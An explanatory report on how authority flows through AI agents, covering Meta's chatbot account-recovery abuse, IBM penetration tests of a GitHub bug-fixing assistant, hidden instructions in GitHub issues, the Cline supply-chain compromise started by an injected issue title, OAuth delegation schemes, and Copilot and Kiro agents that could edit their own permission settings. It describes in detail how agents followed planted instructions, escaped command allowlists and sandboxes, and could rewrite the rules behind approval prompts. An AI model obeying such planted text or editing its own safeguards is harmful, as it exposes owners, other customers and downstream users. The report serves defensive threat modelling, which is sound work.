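| A code sent to a new address | The requester can read mail at that address | It has no connection to the account |
| A familiar location | The connection seems to come from near the owner's home | An attacker can disguise a location |
| A selfie video | The face resembles the owner's | AI can generate a likeness |
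| A familiar device | The requester has a device the owner has used | A thief or relative may have it |
| A link sent to the address on file | The requester can read the owner's mail | It is no help if the owner has lost the mailbox |

Sending a one-time code and checking the reply is a real test that software can carry out perfectly, but in the attackers' video it proved only that the attacker controlled their own mailbox. A threat model should therefore record that the user must enter a code, where the code goes, and how that address came to be on the account.

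Location seems to have been the other main signal. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) advertised better recognition of usual devices and familiar locations, along with an optional selfie video. MacRumors inferred from the attacks that Meta was treating location as proof of ownership, and reported that attackers had used AI to get past the selfie check where it appeared. Meta has not confirmed either point in its notices. Location is useful for spotting a suspicious login, where it can only add a reason to refuse, but it is a much weaker reason to hand over an account because an attacker can choose which location the system detects.

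Each extra demand for evidence also shuts out some genuine owners. Meta's support had a poor reputation, and the blog that Krebs on Security quotes says recovering a valuable account could take weeks. Meta reported in December 2025 that the relative success rate of recovering hacked accounts in the US and Canada had risen by more than 30 per cent that year. It gave no starting rate, so the rise could have been from 20 to 26 per cent or from 60 to 78. Meta was still testing the chat assistant then, so the figure is weak evidence of the benefit of letting a chatbot reset passwords.

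When there is no strong evidence that the requester owns the account, a designer can give the assistant less authority. The assistant might open a recovery case and alert the existing address, and a separate service would attach the new address only after several days. The delay would annoy a genuine owner, but it would give an owner under attack time to object. A warning without a delay protects the owner much less. Jane Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, told Reuters that her accounts were among those compromised. She had written that she received repeated reset messages and that someone changed her password without her knowledge.

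Human support agents can also be fooled by such requests, as Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, pointed out to Krebs on Security. The Next Web is therefore too generous in arguing that a human agent would have verified the requester's identity, and it mentions thieves who bribed telecom staff. Automation changes the scale of the problem. At the assistant's launch, Meta (2026) promised responses that typically took under five seconds. A flaw in a service that fast can expose thousands of accounts before anyone notices a pattern.

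### Agents that a whole office shares

Many workplace agents also have more authority than their users, even though those users have already logged in. The agent makes requests for a whole department through one service account, so the database checks only the agent's rights.

In an article contributed to The Hacker News, the vendor Wing Security describes a company of about 1,000 people that gives a marketing agent broad access to customer data in Databricks, a data platform. A new employee with deliberately limited permissions asks the agent to analyse churn, the rate at which customers leave. The answer includes sensitive details about particular customers, whose records the employee could not have opened directly. Wing Security sells software for finding such gaps and does not name the company, so the example illustrates the problem without showing how common it is. Quarkslab's test with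 patient records is stronger evidence that an agent can expose data in this way.

Every component in Wing Security's example followed a bad configuration, although Wing Security says that nothing was misconfigured. Unlike Instagram, the company in the example knew who was asking and what that person could read, so it could have passed the employee's identity to the database and applied the intersection rule.

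The rule might still be too strict here. The company may want a new employee to know the churn rate without seeing individual customer records, but without access to those records, the agent cannot calculate the rate. A better arrangement would let a fixed program read the records and return only totals. The program would also need a minimum group size, because the churn rate for a single customer reveals whether that customer left.

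The shared account's logs also lack information that an investigator would need. A typical entry would show that the marketing agent read certain records at 10:14, but not whether the new employee, the head of marketing or an overnight job had asked for them. Amazon's service roles have this limitation too. If someone discovers a leak, the company can switch the agent off, but it may not be able to tell which employee received the data or which earlier requests to review.

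Meta faced a related difficulty in telling attackers from owners who had recovered their own accounts, because an account's name in a log does not reliably show who used the account.

Service accounts do have advantages. Wing Security acknowledges that central credentials let an agent work continuously without a user's involvement. A nightly report, for example, has no user waiting for it, and a job that runs on an employee's personal rights may stop when that employee leaves. Administrators also have one account to review and one credential to revoke, which is easier than finding every copy of an agent that runs under an employee's login. For work the company itself has ordered, such as the nightly report, a service account with narrow rights is probably the right choice.

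When an individual employee makes a request, the system needs to identify the employee as well as the agent. Tokens that name both can pass this information to the database. Without such tokens, the harness can still record who requested each action and check that person's rights before it uses the service account. The harness should take the name from the company's login system. If the model fills it in, it may accept whatever name the user gives, and someone reading the log could mistake a false name for evidence of who made the request.

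## Repository agents: strangers' text and the owner's authority

Wing Security's marketing agent took requests only from employees, whom the company could identify. An agent that works on a public software project also reads text from strangers. Many projects keep their code in a repository on GitHub, a hosting site where anyone with an account can usually report a bug by opening an "issue". Only people with write access can change the code. An agent that fixes bugs reads these issues and has write access, which most people who can open an issue lack.

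### An assistant that fixes reported bugs

In 2025 IBM Research ran penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses) on two proprietary agent products. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, report the results. The first product was an assistant that diagnoses and repairs bugs reported on GitHub, and its work involved four parties:

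- a contributor, who writes an issue or comments on it
- an owner, meaning anyone with write access, who tags the issue to start the assistant
- the agent, which has access to the repositories the owner chose during installation
- the platform, the cloud service that runs the agent and stores copies of the repositories it works on

The assistant worked in two stages. After the first tag, one or more agents received the issue, all its comments and a copy of the repository. They looked for the faulty code and described a fix in words. A majority vote or another model picked one proposal, which the assistant posted as a comment. If the owner then added an editing tag, a second set of agents turned the proposal into code. The owner received the result as a comment or a pull request, a proposed change that someone with write access has to accept.

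The testers defined two threat actors. A malicious contributor can read the code and open issues but cannot change anything, so they need an innocent owner to add the tag. A malicious owner controls one registered repository and can plant hostile material in its code and issues. This owner is entitled to run the assistant on their own project but is an outsider to other projects and to the platform.

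Contributors had a lot of influence. The assistant didn't try to reproduce bugs, but compared the error messages quoted in the issue with the repository's code, and when they disagreed it often treated the issue as correct. A contributor could invent an error and lead the assistant to change its working copy of the code to match it. The real repository stayed the same, but the proposed fix was based on false evidence. Having several agents vote probably helps little, because they have all read the same issue. The assistant also gave detailed feedback on failed attacks, so an attacker could practise on a repository of their own.

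The developers had limited the assistant's command line to an approved list, based on the commands that agents often used in benchmark tests. But the list restricted only what the assistant could start directly. Some ordinary programs for searching and editing files can start other programs, and the testers used them to run whatever they liked.

From there the testers reached the platform. The assistant's container should have isolated it from the rest of the service, but the container could open outside connections and read internal storage that held copies of other subscribed repositories. The platform's monitoring did not flag this because the activity came from a trusted internal service. The testers worked on an isolated pre-production copy, so their result shows what an attacker could have done, not that a theft took place. They also had the source code, though they say it only saved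 them time.

The second test covered a service on which customers build their own chatbots. A customer could run any program on the service through a debugging page, without using prompt injection or involving a model. The containers were again poorly isolated, and files persisted between sessions, so one customer might have found another's files. A model that resisted every hostile issue would therefore not have made this kind of platform secure.

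### Tagging as consent

The IBM team asked the assistant's developers what protection they had relied on. The developers answered that an owner who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". This argument has some merit, because the tag is a deliberate act by a person with write access, who installed the assistant and had the chance to read the issue first.

That person could not see all of the text, though. GitHub displays an issue as a formatted page, which leaves out some of the raw text. The testers put instructions in a link with no visible label, so the owner saw blank space while the agent received the instructions in full. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found a real example from July 2026 in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent. The issue looked like an ordinary bug report to a maintainer, but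 it contained a hidden comment instructing the project's own agent to copy out a credential. They write that the maintainer and the agent "read two different documents". An owner who tags such an issue has approved only the text visible on the page.

Even if the page showed everything, the owner would not know what the agent was going to do with the text, and would probably expect a comment or a patch rather than commands that take over the vendor's servers. More importantly, the developers' position fails even for an owner who reads every character, because the owner had no right to read other customers' repositories and so could not have given that right to the agent.

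Someone may also add a comment after the owner has applied the label. Sood describes a safeguard in *Claude Code Action Bug*. Claude Code Action runs Anthropic's Claude agent in response to GitHub events. The safeguard checks that the person who applied a label has write permission, and it withholds comments made after the triggering event. One version tied these two checks to different events, so what the agent read could differ from what the person had authorised.

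It is more reasonable to treat the tag as consent to start the work. Accepting a pull request is better-informed consent, because the owner can read the proposed change. Even this consent has limits. The testers considered attacks such as a patch that does no immediate damage to the repository but harms other projects that later use its code. And by the time the owner reviews a patch, the agent has already run its commands on the platform.

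Removing hidden text would help. Nakibly and Babo replayed 43 real attacks against five recent models, using dummy tools. Four models never carried out the planted instruction. The fifth, a small and fast one, did so in 8 cases, but in none when the researchers removed HTML comments, where such instructions are usually hidden. This filter would have missed the IBM testers' empty link, which is not an HTML comment. Giving the agent only the text that the formatted page displays would be safer.

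Such a filter would also remove hidden text that projects use. Of the 2,281 hidden messages to AI that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, pull requests and comments, two thirds were notes from projects to their own agents. They recommend filtering by author, removing hidden text from outsiders and keeping what the project's members and bots write. This would also remove forged notes. They found 47 hidden notes that recorded an approval or a skipped check, and anyone who can comment could type a similar one.

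### The Cline compromise

On 21 December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations, added an automated job that ran Claude on every new issue to sort and answer it, without requiring a tag. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account. Any GitHub user could start the job by opening an issue, and the agent had command-line access. Claude Code Action, which ran the agent, normally starts only for people with write access. Anthropic's *Security* documentation describes the option that lifts this limit as risky and reserves it for jobs with extremely limited permissions.

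Cline had limited the agent's permissions on GitHub so that it could read the code and write to issues, but not change the code. However, the job that ran the agent shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs keep to save time, with the job that published Cline's nightly test releases. Anyone who controlled the agent's job could plant files in the cache for the nightly job to load and run, and the nightly job held Cline's publishing credentials.

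Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that those credentials could also publish regular releases. The registries that distribute Cline tie a credential to a publisher or a package, and Cline used the same publishers and packages for both kinds of release. Cline told Khan that its regular release process required a maintainer's approval, but a thief with the credentials could publish without going through that process.

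Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, without a useful reply. Meanwhile he had tested the attack on a public copy of the repository, where Claude followed the planted instruction every time. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026), a reconstruction from public GitHub records, an unknown user opened an issue on the real project on 28 January. Its title, copied from Khan's tests, contained an instruction for the agent to install a package before continuing.

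Khan went public on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes. It then began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes its command-line program, and left the exposed one active. The next day an anonymous correspondent told Khan that the stolen credentials still worked. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all. On 17 February someone used the surviving npm token to publish an altered release that also installed OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that users had not asked for. The altered release was the current version for about eight hours, and StepSecurity recorded about 4,000 downloads.

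Accounts differ on how certain it is that the issue led to the theft. An earlier post by Bargury, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, calls the issue the confirmed point of entry, while SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. Khan thought the issue-sorting job was the most obvious route, but unproven. The copied title is strong evidence of an attempt, and the nightly job failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way that suggests a tampered cache. The route below is therefore very likely, though the middle steps are partly inferred.

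| Step | Who wanted it | Whose authority it used |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger opens an issue | The stranger | The stranger's own right to open issues |
| The job starts Claude and gives it the title | Cline, for every new issue | The project's, including its paid access to Claude |
| Claude runs the command in the title | The stranger | The issue-sorting job's |
| The stranger's program plants files in the cache | The stranger | The issue-sorting job's right to write to the cache |
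| The nightly job loads the files and exposes its credentials | Cline wanted the nightly release; the stranger wanted the credentials | The nightly job's |
| Someone publishes the altered release | An unknown person | Cline's, through its npm token |
| The release installs OpenClaw | The unknown person; the user wanted only Cline | The user's own, on the user's machine |

The stranger started with only the right to open an issue. A reviewer who checked only the agent's GitHub permissions would have found them modest, because the dangerous route went through a cache that did not appear in any permission setting. Rizwan now describes the arrangement as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning access to a command line.

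This was an authority gap, since the person who started the agent had no right to run programs on Cline's machines. The intersection rule would have given the agent only a stranger's rights, which are enough to read public code and reply to an issue. If Cline also wanted the agent to label issues, it could have made a narrow exception. The IBM assistant had both kinds of fault. The invented error was misdirection, because the owner was entitled to change the code, while access to other subscribers' repositories was an authority gap.

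OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), the security advisory for the altered release, rates the release as low severity. Rizwan defends a similar view, pointing out that the main program was unchanged and that OpenClaw is legitimate software. Bargury thinks the incident could hardly have been more severe. A low rating is defensible for what the release contained, although StepSecurity warns that OpenClaw keeps running after the user removes Cline. But a low rating is wrong for a threat model, which has to consider what the thief could have published with the same token.

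Most of Cline's fixes are to ordinary software. Its release jobs no longer use the cache, and npm releases no longer depend on a long-lived token that someone could steal. Either change would have blocked this route to an altered release, even if the model had followed the instructions in every hostile title.

### Four questions to answer separately

The term "the user" is misleading in both cases. A threat model for a repository agent should record four things separately.

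| Question | IBM's tested assistant | Cline's issue-sorting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who may write what the agent reads? | Anyone who can open or comment on an issue | Anyone with a GitHub account |
| Who may start it? | An owner, by adding a tag | Anyone with a GitHub account, by opening an issue |
| Whose credentials can it use? | The assistant's access to the owner's repository, and the platform's access to internal storage | The issue-sorting job's and, through the cache, the publishing credentials of the nightly job |
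| Who bears the harm? | The owner, people who use the owner's code, other subscribers and the platform | Cline and the people who installed the altered release |

Limiting who can start a job doesn't necessarily keep strangers' text out of it. In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 1,033 ready-made components for adding AI to GitHub's automated jobs and found that only 21 let a project specify who may start them. They then traced strangers' text through 13,392 jobs and identified 496 exploitable flaws. Their method counts a job as protected if only a trusted person can apply the label that starts it, but a stranger's instructions still reached IBM's assistant, which had this protection. The number of exposed jobs is therefore probably higher than their results suggest.

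Actual attacks seem to be rare. Nakibly and Babo found only 43 in about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, but they counted only instructions hidden in HTML comments, which leaves out the empty link in IBM's test and the visible title in Cline's case. Of the 43 attacks, 24 were aimed at a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 tried to steal secrets. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that outsiders can start without anyone's approval, and two of its attacks worked on GitLab and Hugging Face as well as GitHub.

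A list of an agent's credentials has to include those its designers never meant it to use. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code Action removed secrets from its command line's environment, but its file-reading tool could still read the model's API key and possibly other credentials held by the same job.

Harm can fall on people who appear in none of the other rows. The AI Incident Database lists Cline both as a deployer of the system and as one of those harmed, together with users of its command-line program. Those users had not written the issue, started the agent or chosen its permissions. A project's maintainers can also attack visitors through the README, the introductory page of a repository, which visitors' agents read. Nakibly and Babo found one README that contained a hidden instruction to buy a cryptocurrency token. The attacker was the project's lead developer, and the intended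 victim was the visitor. An analyst should therefore answer the four questions for each source of text instead of assuming that owners are safe and outsiders are not.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent separates strangers' text from the owner's authority fairly well. Only people with write access can start the agent, and it never receives comments from anyone else. It can push code to only one branch, and a person must review its pull requests before merging them. The person who asked for a change cannot approve it. GitHub removes hidden HTML comments from issues, but a stranger's visible text can still reach the agent when someone with write access assigns it the issue. The restrictions on what the agent can change then matter more than the owner's decision to start it.

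## Delegation tokens: passing a user's authority through a chain of agents

GitHub can check who assigned an issue to its coding agent, because that person has logged in to GitHub. The check is harder when an agent hands part of a job to a second agent, which then calls a service that another company runs. That service has no record of the user's login, but an access token can show whom the request is for and how much of that person's authority the second agent may use.

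### Access tokens and OAuth

An access token is a piece of data that a program sends with a request to show what it may do. OAuth 2.0, the framework behind most "connect your account" buttons, lets a program obtain a token for someone's account without learning the password. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how this works for an agent:

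1. The agent sends the user's browser to an authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. The user logs in there and approves the access that the agent wants.
3. The authorization server sends a code back to the agent through the browser.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the authorization server and trades the code for a token.
5. The agent presents the token to the service that holds the data, which checks it before responding.

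The token is often a signed record that lists the user, the agent, the service that should accept it, an expiry time and its scopes, which are the kinds of access it allows. The signature lets the service detect any alteration.

Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require that the model never have access to the agent's credentials, because injected text cannot make a model reveal a token it has never received. A system can also tie a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief needs the key as well.

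### Impersonation and delegation

When an agent passes work to another program, that program needs its own token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the standard also known as RFC 8693, defines how a program can trade one token for another. The request must include a token for the user (the "subject") and may include one for the program that will do the work (the "actor").

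| | Impersonation | Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Who appears in the new token | The user | The user and the actor |
| Whose rights the service can check | The user's | Both |
| What the service's log can show | The user acted | The actor acted for the user |

Under impersonation, the service cannot distinguish the agent from the user. The token may still be narrow and short-lived, but the service cannot look up the agent's rights to apply the intersection rule. A request without an actor token can only lead to impersonation. The actor token is optional, so a developer who omits it gets no error, and the issued token does not identify the agent.

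A delegated token can also record the chain of actors. Its "act" field identifies the current actor and can contain another "act" field identifying the previous one, and so on back to the first. A service must base its access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor; earlier actors are "informational only".

This rule affects Tallam's proposal to intersect the rights of everyone in the chain. A service that follows the standard is not allowed to compute that intersection from the nested list, so the authorization server has to do it when it issues each token. The standard does not require a new token to be narrower than the old one, so the last token in a complete, correctly signed chain can grant broader rights than one in the middle.

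A smaller risk is requesting more access than the agent needs. If a program requests several scopes for several services in one token, the request covers every scope at every service. An agent that needs to read from the invoice store and send through the mail server should therefore get a separate token for each.

### Where the proposals for agents stand

Token exchange is a finished standard, but the documents that adapt it to agents are mostly drafts. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, combine existing protocols rather than propose a new one. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has adopted their text, and by 9 September 2026 the group's draft had replaced their own version. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, not that it has approved it.

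Other drafts disagree about how much is missing from existing specifications. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that they give no consistent way to represent the actor across kinds of token. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) narrows authority through token exchange without defining new token fields. Both could be right, because a company that runs all its own services can decide what "act" contains, but a chain that crosses several companies needs a shared convention.

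Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. Where a server supports it, each token works only at that server, and the server must not pass the tokens it receives to another service. If a token lacks a scope that an action needs, the server can reply with the missing scope, and the agent's software can then request a wider token, a process MCP calls step-up authorization.

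Practice lags well behind the specification. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 7,973 live servers in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, cited in *Delegation Without Trust*. More than 40 per cent offered tools without any authentication. All 119 OAuth servers they tested had at least one authentication flaw.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues described a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew over 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST is still asking for comments on what the project should cover, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page now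 uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI").

### Alice and her two agents

Suppose Alice is allowed to read her company's invoices, send mail and approve payments of up to $5,000. She asks her main agent to find out how much the company owes its supplier Northfield. The main agent delegates reading Northfield's invoices to a sub-agent.

Attenuation is the rule that delegated authority may shrink at each step but never grow. Write S₀ for Alice's rights, Sᵢ for the rights that reach the agent at step i, and Tᵢ for the most that the agent's role and subtask call for. Then

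Sᵢ = Sᵢ₋₁ ∩ Tᵢ.

| | Read invoices | Send mail | Approve payments | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice (S₀)** | All | Yes | Up to $5,000 | |
| **Main agent (S₁)** | All | No | No | One hour |
| **Sub-agent (S₂)** | Northfield's only | No | No | Ten minutes |

An intersection never contains more than either of its parts, so S₂ lies within S₁ and S₁ within S₀. If malicious text in an invoice causes the main agent to request a payment right for the sub-agent, T₂ will include payments, but S₁ doesn't, so S₂ won't either. This holds even if the attacker fully controls both models, as long as software outside them computes the intersection.

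That software could be the main agent's harness instead of the authorization server. Macaroons, a type of capability token, let any holder add a restriction, such as "Northfield only", that no holder can remove, so the harness could narrow the token before passing it on. As Surapani and colleagues note, this works only if the service that receives the token can interpret the restriction.

Now suppose the sub-agent also works for the accounts department at night and has its own credential for approving payments of up to $50,000. One of Northfield's invoices contains an instruction to transfer $20,000 immediately. The sub-agent's model generates a request for the transfer, and the harness attaches the broader credential.

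The payment service receives a valid token that names the sub-agent as its subject and doesn't mention Alice. It pays four times Alice's limit, although she delegated no payments for this task. The delegation chain from Alice worked correctly, but the transfer didn't use it. Attenuation limits the token an agent receives but doesn't restrict the agent's other credentials.

The payment service could identify the token as the sub-agent's own, but it could not detect that the request came from Alice's task. Agents also use their own tokens for legitimate work, such as the nightly job, so the token alone did not show that anything was wrong. The security pages of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) warn of the same fault in servers that stand between an agent and another company's service. MCP's ban on passing tokens along does not prevent the fault here, because the sub-agent used its own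 token.

The company can fix this by keeping the broader credential out of reach while the sub-agent works for Alice. It can run the nightly job under a separate identity and give the harness only Alice's delegated token during her task. An analyst reviewing a delegation scheme should therefore check what other credentials each agent in the chain holds.

### What a valid chain proves

A valid token proves that the authorization server granted a particular agent specific rights over Alice's data, and that the grant has not expired. If the server attenuates rights properly, the token also shows that those rights do not exceed Alice's own. The service and anyone who later investigates can use this as evidence.

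A signed chain of delegation tokens doesn't prove that Alice wants the action. The main agent gives the sub-agent a summary of her request, which may leave out a condition or include text that a stranger wrote. In the earlier invoice payment, the chain would have named the employee and both agents, but not the supplier.

Two permitted actions can be unsafe together even when every token in the chain is valid. Suppose Alice lets an agent read confidential contracts and send mail, and an attacker plants an instruction to mail a contract to a competitor. Each request passes its authorization check, as in the staff directory leak. The fault is harder to spot when one sub-agent reads the contract and another sends the mail, because neither holds both rights.

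*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes forbidding such combinations. Each agent's scope includes a list of pairs of action types that may not both occur in one session. When one agent delegates to another, the sub-agent may use only the resources and actions that both scopes permit, as in Alice's case, but it is bound by the forbidden pairs from both lists. It therefore cannot drop any of its parent's restrictions.

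A gateway outside the model keeps the set H of action types that the session has already used. It refuses a new action of type t if

{h, t} ∈ X for some h in H.

The history is essential because a harmless session and a harmful one use the same token and may make the same request to send mail. They differ in whether some agent in the chain has read a confidential file, and only a record of the whole chain can show that.

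Muruaga proves that no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome if X contains a pair of actions which that outcome requires. One action of the pair has to come later, and by then the other is in H, so the gateway refuses the later one. The gateway also has to check requests one at a time, because otherwise two sub-agents acting at the same moment could both pass before either action was recorded.

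Some leaks involve no forbidden pair of actions. For example, an agent can read a confidential file, write its contents to an ordinary file, and send that file to a colleague. To prevent such leaks, Muruaga also forbids certain ordered sequences of three or more actions.

For the main tests, which used tasks from AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on whether a model resisted the attack. The InjecAgent tests instead checked whether the policy would block the attacker's tool, given what the agent had already done.

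| Attack | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: changing records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |

The zeros are impressive, but they depend on a complete list. When Muruaga removed one pair from X, data theft on InjecAgent succeeded in 39.9 per cent of cases. A company has to write its list before seeing the attacks. The 60.4 per cent consists of single actions within the agent's rights, such as one harmful payment, which no rule about combinations can catch. Most of the improvement on deletions and changes came from a separate check against the declared task.

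The system also reduced completion of users' tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve actions it had held back. Part of the reason is that a pair of action types describes an agent's behavior only crudely. For example, an agent that has read a contract is then not allowed to mail a lunch order. A session's declared task can permit a pair in advance, which is necessary if Alice wants the agent to mail her lawyer a summary of the contracts. But the rule then no longer protects those contracts in that session, and only a limit on recipients would stop the agent from mailing them to someone else.

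The history also ends with the session. In one of Muruaga's tests, an attacker succeeded by splitting the reading and the sending between two sessions. This is a serious gap for agents that keep files or memory between sessions. Surapani and colleagues describe another leak that a list of pairs would probably miss, in which an assistant combines a calendar, locations and contacts and infers a relationship that none of them reveals alone.

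### The gap analysis of multi-agent systems

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, assesses how much of this protection existing tools provide. It considers four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that exceeds its task's permissions because of injected text, and a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs. It derives eight requirements from these threats and uses them to evaluate three toolkits for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen), MCP's authorization rules and several identity standards.

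The methods differ in strength. For LangGraph, the researchers ran a real workflow with a script in place of the model and checked whether tool calls outside the task went through. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and judged MCP and the other standards from their specifications.

| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen by default | MCP authorization | OAuth token exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
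| Authority traceable to a person at every hop | No | Partly | Yes |
| Authority can only narrow | No | No | Partly |
| Token tied to its holder | No | Partly | No |
| Short-lived credentials | No | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic key rotation | No | Disputed | No |
| Revocation that reaches enforcement points | No | Disputed | No |
| Complete, tamper-evident audit | No | Disputed | Partly |
| Decisions made outside the model | No | Partly | No |

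"Disputed" marks three places where one of the paper's tables rates MCP as partial and the other rates it as absent, so the individual ratings are rough. The general finding is better supported, since Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit also found that LangGraph does not check the values in tool calls by default. The toolkits don't claim to be authorization systems and leave authorization to the developer, so their failing ratings are less damning than they look.

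The researchers then built a broker, a program of about 160 lines that issues narrowed tokens and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with a narrowed token, compared with all 8,100 with its parent's broad token. The average was low because the simulated tasks were small but, more importantly, it stays the same as the company adds tools. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens, although a stolen token still worked for an attacker who could also present the victim agent's identity.

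The paper reports that the broker blocks all four threats, but this overstates its protection against the confused deputy, since narrowing a grant cannot stop an attacker who wants something the grant still allows. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind. They have not yet tested the broker with a live model or inside any of the toolkits. Their results are good evidence that narrowing works as designed, but weak evidence of how often it would stop a real attack.

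### Revocation during a task

Suppose the main agent gets its one-hour token at 10:00 and the sub-agent's ten-minute token at 10:05. At 10:07 Alice sees something odd and cancels the task. The authorization server revokes the main agent's token, but the sub-agent may be able to keep reading invoices until 10:15.

This follows from the design of token exchange. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a single event that leaves no close link between the old token and the new one. A system may pass a revocation down the chain, as the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* does, but the standard does not provide for this in general. And a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time would not detect the revocation anyway.

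Designers can shorten the gap in three ways. The service can check each token with the authorization server, which adds a request every time. Tokens can expire after a minute or two. Or the authorization server can send a notice, and Kasselman and colleagues require any service that receives one to stop using the affected tokens and any decisions it has stored. For an agent that can make payments, it seems worth combining short lifetimes with notices, because a notice may arrive late and a minute is long enough for many transfers.

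Attenuation narrows authority from one agent to the next, but a single agent's authority can also widen over time through step-up. The Agentic AI Foundation points out that agents' tasks may run for extended periods and need more privileges as new information turns up. MCP therefore advises software to request its earlier scopes again whenever it steps up, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. As a result, an agent that needed payment rights for one step may keep them for the rest of the task.

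A token can also remain usable after its purpose has ended. Surapani and colleagues observe that a call that is valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth, because the user has changed the instructions or the work is done. The agent's instructions may also have changed, so it is unclear when it needs fresh approval. Asking Alice to approve every step would keep her authorization current, but it would also tire her and encourage her to grant broad, lasting permissions.

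Revoking a token also does not undo what an agent has already done with it. By 10:07 the sub-agent may have put several invoices into its model's input, and revocation does not remove them.

### Can a scope express a task?

Alice asked what the company owes Northfield, but her token permits reading Northfield's invoices for any purpose, including to benefit a competitor. Critics conclude that scopes, however finely divided, cannot express what a task means. Kasselman and colleagues in effect concede this, since their draft excludes the step of translating a plain-language task into a set of permissions.

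One response is to put more facts into the token. In the same draft, a transaction token can fix details such as the amount of a payment, so that a program later in the chain cannot reuse the token for a larger sum. This protects a decision after someone has made it, so it would not have helped with the invoice payment, where the amount came from the supplier.

Another approach, used by PAuth, is to derive narrow permissions from parts of the user's request. Surapani and colleagues, who include PAuth in their review, object that a request can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user meant. Fixing the permissions before the agent reads any outside text, as CaMeL does with its sequence of steps, reduces the second danger. Step-up lacks this advantage because the request for more authority comes mid-task, when the agent may already have read hostile text.

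Muruaga's system also takes a declaration of the task before the session starts and compares each action with it. Eighteen attacks on AgentDojo still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action that the task required, most often creating a calendar entry. A more detailed declaration would catch some of these attacks, but it would take more work to write.

The remaining option is to ask the user for approval just before a risky action. Kasselman and colleagues insist that the authorization server must confirm the approval itself, for example through a message to the user's phone, rather than rely on a click in the agent's own window. This at least prevents a hijacked agent from reporting an approval that Alice never gave. Surapani and colleagues suggest asking only for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, and using narrow tokens for routine reading.

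Scopes remain a good way to withhold authority that a task doesn't need. But the critics are right that scopes don't capture what a user means, so when a task does need some authority, something else has to establish that a particular use of it is the one Alice wanted.

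## Copilot and Kiro: coding assistants that could edit their own settings

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Kiro, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), usually run on the developer's machine under the developer's account, so the operating system lets them do anything the developer could do. The harness sets tighter limits, letting the assistant edit the project's files freely but requiring the developer's approval for riskier actions, such as running a command. A coding assistant is thus supposed to have less authority than its user, unlike Meta's recovery assistant, which had more.

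Approval prompts limit what an agent can do only if the agent cannot change the rules behind them or get another program to act for it. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found that Copilot and Kiro could do both by editing files.

### Settings among the project files

Copilot runs inside VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and AWS built Kiro on the same foundation. VS Code's term for a project folder is "workspace." A workspace contains the project's source code and can also contain editor settings, so that everyone on the project gets the same ones.

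Coding assistants mainly edit files, so both products let the agent write to the workspace without asking. The editor applied changes to many of its settings as soon as they were saved, whether a developer or an agent had made them. The agent could therefore rewrite permission rules as well as code.

### Copilot and the setting behind its prompts

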